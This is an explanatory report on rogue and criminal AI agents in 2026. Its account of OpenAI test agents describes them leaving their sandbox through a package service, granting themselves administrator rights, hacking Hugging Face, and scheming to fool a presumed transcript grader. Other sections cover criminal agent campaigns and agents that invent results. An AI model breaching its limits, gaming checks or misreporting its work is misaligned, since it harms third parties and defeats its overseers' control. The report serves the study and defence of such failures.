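# Malicious AI agents, algorithmic enforcement and digital containment: how plausible the fears are and which safeguards could work

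## What is feared, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can itself send an email, run a program or log in to a server. Its errors can therefore have consequences beyond a single conversation (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). The subject moved from specialist forums into the general news in the summer of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, left their test environments and broke into other companies' computers (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

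Three separate fears meet in the public discussion, and people often argue about one while thinking of another.

One fear is that people will use agents to do harm. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that finds AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. Symantec, a security company, captured the tool's instructions with a decoy server. The operators had named one directive "Skynet" mode, evidently after the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. Because the decoy never carried out the instructions, the capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted but doesn't show how many break-ins succeeded.

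Another fear is that agents will do harm nobody asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic, without specific authorisation, broke through the boundaries around them and acted against real systems.

People also fear automated enforcement, in which a tax office, police force or website uses software to detect a breach, rule on it and apply the penalty before any human has looked at the case. This requires only ordinary code, not an AI agent, and governments had such systems years before language models became useful.

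Separating these fears is practical because they need different remedies. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. It is no use against a criminal, who has no reason to put his own agent in one. Nor does it help someone who receives a wrong debt notice from software that is running where its owner installed it.

Some of the imagery comes from fiction. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a young hacker unwittingly gets into an American military supercomputer that simulates nuclear war. In the game *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020), a barrier called the Blackwall keeps rogue AIs away from the part of the network that people still use.

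### What an agent is made of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It is stored as a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model on suitable hardware. By itself, the model cannot open a document or visit a website.

Developers therefore add tools, which are small programs that each do one job, such as fetching a web page, running a command on a computer or searching a database. They also write a program that runs the model in a loop. This program sends the model the goal and a description of every tool. The model then outputs a request, for example to run a certain command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which outputs the next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

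An operator who wants human approval can add a pause between the request and its execution. Removing that pause is technically trivial and very tempting. The tool that Symantec captured had around 74 tool definitions, and Help Net Security reports that it was allowed to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. At ten seconds per approval, a person working nonstop would need more than eleven days to approve that many steps.

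An agent's parts can be on different computers. The attackers in that case sent their instructions to models on strangers' machines, and the strangers paid for the computing. An agent's weights can be in one data centre and its loop program on a laptop elsewhere, while its commands take effect on a victim's server in a third country. Much of the confusion about AI systems "escaping" comes from mixing up these locations.

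### What "malicious" can mean

"Malicious" can refer to the user's intent. An agent told to steal passwords is malicious in this sense even if it runs on the same model a hospital uses to sort its mail.

"Malicious" can refer to a goal of the system itself. The claim is that training has left the model with a tendency to work towards something harmful, whoever is using it. A "goal" in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness, only behaviour that stays directed at the same outcome when circumstances change. Researchers find it hard to establish that a system has a harmful goal, because the same harmful action can also come from a badly worded task or an error.

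Or "malicious" can refer to nothing more than the effect. Somebody's database is gone, and to its owner the reason is a secondary matter.

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that AI agents can attack a company without malice. Hindustan Times' *Perils of independent, artificial minds* says the models were pursuing a better test score and nobody had instructed them to hack the company. It argues that this is harder to deal with than malice, which defenders can at least identify. A security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* is less impressed, arguing that capability does not show intent and that the attack resulted from careless engineering and "a system doing exactly what it was told to do". Fortune (2026) quotes a similar verdict on the Anthropic incidents.

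The expert is right about capability and intent, but the phrase "exactly what it was told" is harder to defend, at least for the OpenAI case. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, a trade-press summary of the later investigations, some of the agents stated that the attack fell outside their brief and joined in anyway, while a few refused. This does not show that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. But the instructions alone cannot explain the behaviour, since agents given the same kind of task in the same test acted differently.

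Specialists call harm caused by bad users misuse and harm caused by bad systems misalignment, and nearly everyone in the field relies on the distinction. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes dropping it as not useful. This is sensible enough for the owner of a server under attack, because the intrusion and the repair look much the same either way. It works less well for anyone who has to decide whom to punish or what to fix at the source, because a prison sentence may deter a malicious user, but retraining the model does nothing about him.

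The law offers a partial way around the problem. According to ITWeb, the EU's AI Act and product liability rules work by identifying a responsible party, usually whoever deployed the system. That party exists whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. The approach runs into serious difficulty only when nobody is running the system any more, and whether that can happen depends on what kind of "escape" is meant.

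### Four kinds of rogue activity

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intended. People disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 fit that description. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) uses the term without hesitation, but worries that loose talk of AIs that have "broken out" will make people overreact to some things and underreact to others. He distinguishes four kinds of activity.

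*Breaking in* means getting into a computer system without permission. Sourbut treats this as a familiar nuisance. Criminals, viruses and phishing emails do it every day, and he puts the cost in the trillions of dollars a year worldwide. He still calls the problem largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and closing the holes that attackers look for. It is an open question whether defenders can keep up if AI agents break in faster and in greater numbers.

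*Breaking out*, or breakout, means that an agent reaches systems outside the environment its operator set up for it, while the model still runs on the operator's computers. The Hugging Face attack was both a breakout and a break-in. The agents ran code on other people's servers, but OpenAI could still switch off the models that produced the commands. ITWeb reports that the company began shutting the runs down after its monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July.

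In a *full escape*, the model runs on hardware that its developer does not control and cannot turn off. If the model's weights are secret, someone or something would first have to copy them out, which specialists call exfiltration, and then find machines powerful enough to run them. Open-weight models don't have to be stolen, because anyone can download, run and alter them, and their developers lose the ability to shut them down once the weights are published. A copy that keeps itself running without a person operating it would still be new.

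*Infiltration as an insider* is the least dramatic of the four. In computer security, an insider is someone who already has valid access, such as a disgruntled employee with a password. An AI agent can become an insider once a company gives it accounts, access to its code and permission to make changes. It doesn't need to break in, because the company has already granted it access. ITWeb recommends that company boards ask a question relevant to this risk: which of our agents hold credentials that outlive the person who created them?

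Sourbut says breaking in and breaking out have already happened. He calls full escape and infiltration hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". He deliberately leaves aside why AI systems go rogue, which makes his scheme easier to use because one can say which of the four took place without first determining the system's goal. But an agent can break in without going rogue, for example when it breaks into a bank on a criminal's orders.

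### Detecting, deciding, imposing

Algorithmic enforcement is the use of software to detect breaches of a rule, decide on them or impose the consequence, with little or no human judgement. For example, a speed camera detects a possible breach by measuring a car's speed and photographing its number plate. A person or program must then decide whether there was a breach and who committed it. The software may have misread the plate, a thief may have been driving, or the driver may have been taking someone to hospital. The consequence is a fine and, if nobody pays it, perhaps a deduction from the owner's wages.

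An authority can automate any of these stages and leave the others to people. Automating detection alone mainly raises concerns about surveillance. A false alarm does limited damage if a competent person reviews it before anyone acts on it. When software also decides the case and imposes the penalty, a false alarm leads directly to a penalty, and the person penalized is the first human to examine the case.

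Scale makes this worse. A rule that is wrong in one case out of a hundred yields ten thousand wrong decisions in a million, and software makes the same mistake each time. Clerks may make more mistakes, but theirs vary, and some clerks will notice that a letter makes no sense.

A process can include a human without involving human judgement. An official who has twenty seconds per case and sees only the software's verdict will approve nearly everything. It is more informative to ask who can stop a penalty before it takes effect, what that person sees, and whether the citizen must prove innocence afterwards or the authority must prove the breach.

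### How traffic moves, and where a wall can stand

The Indian Express describes two approaches to keeping AI systems under human control. Alignment research tries to make a system reliably pursue the objectives its developers intended. The other relies on external control and security. Containment is part of this second approach and covers any measure that limits where an AI system can run, what it can reach or how far it can spread. Understanding what such measures can do requires a rough knowledge of how the internet works.

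Data crosses the internet in packets, short pieces that each carry the numerical address of their destination. To find a website's address, a computer first looks up the site's name in a distributed directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). Machines called routers then pass each packet from one to the next. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, with no central exchange. The networks belong to telephone companies, universities, cloud firms and others, and they constantly announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach.

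Connections can be interfered with at each step. The operator of a directory server can refuse to answer for a certain name. A router can drop packets for a certain address. A network can withdraw its announcements, leaving the rest of the world with no path to it.

A firewall is software or a device that checks each connection against a list of rules and allows or blocks it. The rules typically cover the address at the other end, the type of service and the direction. The outbound filter is the set of rules on which connections a program may make to the outside. For an agent, this filter matters more than the protection against intruders that most people associate with firewalls. A strict outbound filter blocks everything except a short list of permitted connections. Even so, an agent allowed to contact a server to download software may be able to use that server for other things, because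 a rule about destinations doesn't restrict what a connection is used for.

Containment can act at three distances from the agent.

The nearest form of containment surrounds a single agent with a sandbox and an outbound filter. The operator can already set these up alone, without inconveniencing anyone else. But a sandbox is software and has defects, as Hindustan Times notes, and the AI systems inside are now unusually good at finding defects. A security researcher in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) wants much more work on stronger sandboxes. The researcher belongs to a group that published designs for new software and hardware for this purpose in 2025, when some people still dismissed the danger as science fiction.

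The websites and services that agents visit can also defend themselves. They can require a login, limit the number of requests, or ask for proof that a visitor is human or that a known company is responsible for an agent. These measures also work against criminals' agents, which are not confined to a sandbox. But each service has to set up its own defenses, and any that fail to do so remain exposed.

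The broadest measures apply to whole networks and include blocks at internet providers, the disconnection of a region and, in the extreme case, a shutdown. Only network operators and governments can order these measures, which affect everyone who uses the network, including the people trying to repair the damage.

The outer walls of containment, such as websites that block bots, also raise the fear of algorithmic enforcement. When a website's software classes a visitor as a bot and turns her away, it detects, decides and imposes the block within a fraction of a second. A person blocked by mistake needs somebody to complain to.

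## Criminals and spies who use AI agents

An AI agent doesn't have to escape containment to help a criminal attack a company's servers. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP in October 2026 that the biggest current threat from AI comes from people who use it to improve their hacking, rather than from systems that go rogue.

Those who expect a great deal more of this usually argue from proliferation, the spread of a capability into more and more hands. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

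1. AI agents are cheap to copy.
2. Capable open-weight models follow the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep secret, within months.
3. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
4. Some people will want to do harm.
5. A shortage of skilled labour is what has limited the number of attacks.

If all five are true, attacks should become far more common, and many will come from people who could never have managed one before.

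### What a copy costs

Copying an agent's files costs almost nothing, but running the agent costs money. One test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

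These prices are per attempt, whether or not the attack succeeds. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after step 11. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as a second-tier closed model that was seven months older.

Criminals can avoid even the $46 cost by stealing computing power. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) cites a count of 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries that run Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. About half of those servers could carry out actions as well as produce text, which is most of what an agent needs. Infobae also describes an underground market that resold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers for far less than the normal price. The premise therefore holds, and even understates the case, because thieves don't pay to run the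 agents either.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored about as well, and the result depends on what they test.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests into one scale, and 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

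AISI's comparison covers only hacking skills. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might solve to those that normally take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI puts less weight on the networks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls there lacks the hacking skill or just the ability to keep a long plan going.

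Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, adds an earlier and a later measurement.

| Who measured | When | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 releases | Hacking skills | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
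| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |

"Within months" is therefore right on every measurement. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's October figure, which comes from different tests and a newer model (GLM-5.3), is at the top of AISI's range.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI has recorded, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. That fits with a lag of a few months,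 because closed models improved so quickly in 2026.

### Safeguards, motives and skill

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use it, ban accounts or repair a safeguard that fails. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often undo easily. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's own tests.

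This premise needs amending because attackers have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards of closed models too. The difference is that the provider of a closed model can ban them afterwards, which nobody can do to the user of a downloaded model. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic's catalogue of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 includes spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored groups, according to the American broadcaster WDBO. The catalogue can't show how many people misuse AI in total, because it covers only those Anthropic caught using its own models, and the competent ones may well be missing.

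The claim about skilled labour is the most interesting of the five, and the least secure. In its favour, Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) describes a single hacker who used Anthropic's coding agent to extort at least 17 companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) adds a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in tests, models went from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to their first expert-level ones in 2025. CyberScoop reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was claiming that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

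Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, is more cautious. It argues that AI systems still need skilled instruction and supervision, and that a person has to step in when they go wrong, which a beginner can't do.

Nobody stepped in during a case from July 2026, which the security company Sysdig reported as what it called the first ransomware operation run by a language model. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, a person set up the equipment, found the first working credentials and chose the victim. The agent did the rest, including taking over a live database, encrypting it and writing a ransom note. But it had used a random key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note often appears as an example in explanatory texts online. Sysdig's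 research director thinks this was either a coincidence or something the model made up.

This was a catastrophe for the victim but worthless as a business, since extortion only works if victims believe that paying will get their data back. Agents seem to have reduced the skill needed to do damage more than the skill needed to profit from it. Criminals still have to do much of the work themselves, such as laundering money and keeping a reputation among other criminals. This is a reason to expect fewer successful extortionists than the argument implies, but not to expect fewer destroyed databases.

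### "Skynet"

The agent that Symantec's decoy server captured in the summer of 2026 touches nearly every premise. Its purpose was to make money out of other people's computers. The instructions told the model to:

- look for AI models open to the internet, and for leaked keys to paid ones;
- scan for websites built with common software that has known weaknesses;
- break in and copy databases and passwords;
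- install a miner, a program that earns cryptocurrency with the victim's processor and electricity;
- return later to infect the same machines again.

The 70-odd tools covered all of these jobs, as well as the control of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Hijacking the AI models saved the operators money, and Help Net Security notes that it also kept them anonymous and left them with no account that an AI company could close. The agent collected new keys and new open models as it went, so Symantec saw a design "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

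An unreliable agent is much better suited to repetitive crime than to a heist that depends on one long plan. If each step of such a plan had a 1% chance of ruining the whole run, the agent would almost never reach step 1,000. This agent was allowed to run for up to 100,000 steps without approval, even though the technology still invents payment addresses. But it was meant to try one server after another, so a mistake at one would lose the operators only that server.

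The figure of 127,000 requests covers everything that outsiders sent to the decoy, from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for open AI models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files. The figure gives a sense of how many machines are probing AI servers, but it doesn't measure the size of "Skynet". A day after the agent's instructions arrived, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script. The script installed a miner and appeared to be written for servers that handle security camera video.

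It is unknown how many people operated the agent or how many victims it had. TechRadar notes that Symantec gives neither number, but the same article says the agent deployed miners and stole credentials. A decoy that executed nothing can't show that the agent did either. *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, iXBT Live's Russian summary of reporting by The Register, says the researchers have no evidence that the tool was used in real large-scale attacks.

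Other captures make it unlikely that "Skynet" was a one-off. Between March and May 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs caught three separate operators using its decoy servers to direct attack tools or to help probe websites. One had aimed his tool at a working French auction site, Infobae reports. Sysdig observed another such hijacking on 12 June.

Better evidence of an agent at work comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. The agent it studied exposed its operator by starting a file server in its own home directory, which made his files publicly accessible. Unit 42 found that the damage was limited but that the attack system worked from beginning to end. RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security centre at the University of Texas, describes the operator as an opportunist in the Chinese city of Zhuhai with no state programme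 behind him. He had built the system from a permissive model, an open-source framework and published attack code.

### GTG-1002

The most detailed account of spies using an AI agent is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and investigated over the next ten days. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

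An attack began when a person entered a target into a program the attackers had built. The program split the work into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, whose safeguards the attackers had bypassed. Claude surveyed the target's systems, found a weakness, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. It then stopped and wrote a report, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials in especially sensitive systems and what data to take.

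Anthropic's two worked examples show how little time the human spent. Finding and exploiting a weakness took the agent one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes. Copying and sorting a database took the agent two to six hours and the human five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign. The company infers this degree of autonomy from the speed and pattern of the requests, which at their peak came several times a second, faster than anyone could type. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentage. People picked every target and made the most important decisions, so Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention" is misleading about who controlled it, though accurate about who did most of the work.

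The agent was also unreliable. It often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders had reason to be sceptical. Anthropic named no victims, gave no grounds for blaming China, and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could have searched for in their own systems. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the claims were bold and speculative and came without verifiable evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that defenders should use AI more, because it sells AI.

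However, Anthropic's account includes the failure of its own safeguards and a model that made false claims about passwords, which a company inventing an advertisement would probably have left out. Sysdig and Unit 42 have since described, without relying on Anthropic's data, agents that do most of the technical work and make obvious mistakes. The general pattern is credible, but nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check its estimate of 80 to 90%.

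Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers roughly the eight months to August 2026. CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who mass-produced attack code. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company now finds that humans in such operations often oversee the work rather than do it themselves. This was a first in 2025 but had become a pattern within a year, at least among the people Anthropic catches.

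### Cheaper attacks or new ones?

Many security professionals are not very worried by the argument from proliferation. Cisco Talos says AI "does not bring new capabilities" but makes existing ones easier to use. The cases support this view. Symantec found no new technique in "Skynet". GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use every day. JadePuffer got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications.

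All of this is correct, and less comforting than it sounds, because price decides whom it pays to attack. A criminal who is in it for the money will keep trying as long as

*p × G > c*,

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* is what a success brings in and *c* is what an attempt costs. Suppose that a small firm's data would bring $10,000. An expert who needs 20 hours and values his time at $100 an hour spends $2,000 per attempt, so he has to succeed more than one time in five. At $46, the price of a GLM-5.2 run in AISI's test, one success in about 217 attempts covers the cost. The gain and the hourly rate are made up, and an agent will succeed less often than an expert. But it can succeed very much less often and still pay. Dental practices and village schools, which no skilled criminal would have spent half a week on, become worth a try. RSOC gives universities the same warning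 about an attacker's afternoon: "the afternoon costs nothing."

Speed matters too. JadePuffer's agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. Even if each technique is ten years old, that speed changes the problem for a company that relies on somebody reading the alerts on Monday morning.

Agents have also started to improve criminals' tools. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that developed and tested malicious software meant to evade the products that watch company computers for intruders. Developing such software is an old kind of crime, but it used to require a whole department of people. Sophos, the security company that found the lab, linked its operator to an active ransomware group.

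### The same tools for defenders

Anthropic says it keeps releasing such models because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude to analyse the mass of data GTG-1002 left behind. Cisco Talos recommends that defenders build agents to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

Open-weight models help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's test agents. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that works against one attack can be reused against millions of others. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

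Both describe real situations. A software company has the source code, so it can search for security holes before release and repair them for all its customers at once. This is the kind of defence Delangue has in mind. A hospital depends on dozens of suppliers and can't switch off a scanner in the middle of the day to update it. Even if both sides have the same model, an attacker only has to find a hole, while a defender must also repair it, check that the repair breaks nothing and install it on every machine.

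The last stage of that work has become dangerous in itself. Developers of the Firefox browser publish fixes in its source code before the update reaches users, and a fix shows a careful reader where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders needed to deliver the updates sooner. Finding the flaws faster wouldn't have helped, since they had already found them.

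AISI's four to seven months also give organisations with access to the best closed models a head start on defence, before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. A browser maker can use that time, but a clinic with one overworked technician mostly can't and will get more help from routine precautions. After "Skynet", Symantec advised keeping AI models off the open internet, guarding the keys to paid ones, restricting outbound connections from the machines that host AI tools, and having a person approve an agent's sensitive actions. A clinic can do most of this this week, whether or not defenders have better models than attackers.

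## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. About 700 of the agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test and that no person had chosen as a target.

Two long accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, the messages the agents had left each other and about 1,300 transcripts. These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the transcripts show what an agent wrote just before it broke into something.

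### A test with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent receives a program with a known security hole and has to use that hole to obtain a secret string called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other way of getting the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

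Many of the tasks may have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

An agent that gave up would have done no harm, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model that rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained this model to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days.

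Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But all the agents could install software from the same internal package service, which was connected to the internet.

### What OpenAI had already seen

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents it couldn't reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept working on it and tried to get online through the package service, but failed. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own.

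By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections at about that time. A month later, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the package service.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic took the package service down. The security team then found the unauthorised administrator, rebuilt the service and fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

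Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Someone at the company had known about the board since May, but the information hadn't reached the people who decided whether to restart.

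### The message board returns

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the restart. That evening, an agent worked out that its task was impossible because the program discarded the data the agent was supposed to exploit. It left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

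By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and agents on the board concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was running no such check, but the agents spent the following days on ways to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that this work did not improve their scores.

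The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents announced when a shared resource was in use and gave others a chance to veto risky steps, though one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

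Some agents also gave up their own chances of success. Experiments to find out how the scoring worked could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents that had little computing time left or had already spoiled their own attempts. When one of these agents stalled, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds.

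The agents called themselves a "swarm", a word that suggests better coordination than they showed. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and confidently predicted events that never happened. Still, Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

### Four days at Hugging Face

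The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts test data, and they expected to find records there showing how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July the same agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were working on. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a production server, one of the machines that do the company's actual work. The share of agents on the board working on Hugging Face rose from about a fifth before the breakthrough to more than 90% afterwards.

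In less than 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. OpenAI's list of what they reached includes:

- 41 servers on which they ran code;
- four private code repositories, which they copied;
- limited internal data and some private datasets;
- credentials for the company's cloud accounts, its private network and its messaging platform.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many of its users.

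Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the five days to 13 July, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The attack was already fading by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but nobody had shut them down in response to the attack.

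### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters misclassified the investigators as attackers and blocked their requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

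OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

On 19 July an alarm went off about OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained full administrator control of a research cluster, partly by using material the earlier attackers had left behind. Some of these agents ran on another internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. While cleaning up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

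So the victim ended the attack a week before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew about it. OpenAI could have switched off the models at any time, but that ability is of little use until someone knows there is something to stop.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, cut the test environment's access to the package service and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model and locked its weights away.

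The attack also slowed the training of other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it under new safety requirements. OpenAI also delayed the training because it had found early signs that Astra might be capable of hacking at the most dangerous level on the company's scale.

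OpenAI imposed these requirements on itself. Automated monitors now check what capable models do while they are trained or tested with tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

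OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but a little optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors with this incident in mind. The 27 June alarm also reached a person, who let the run continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore be more useful than the monitors, because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure.

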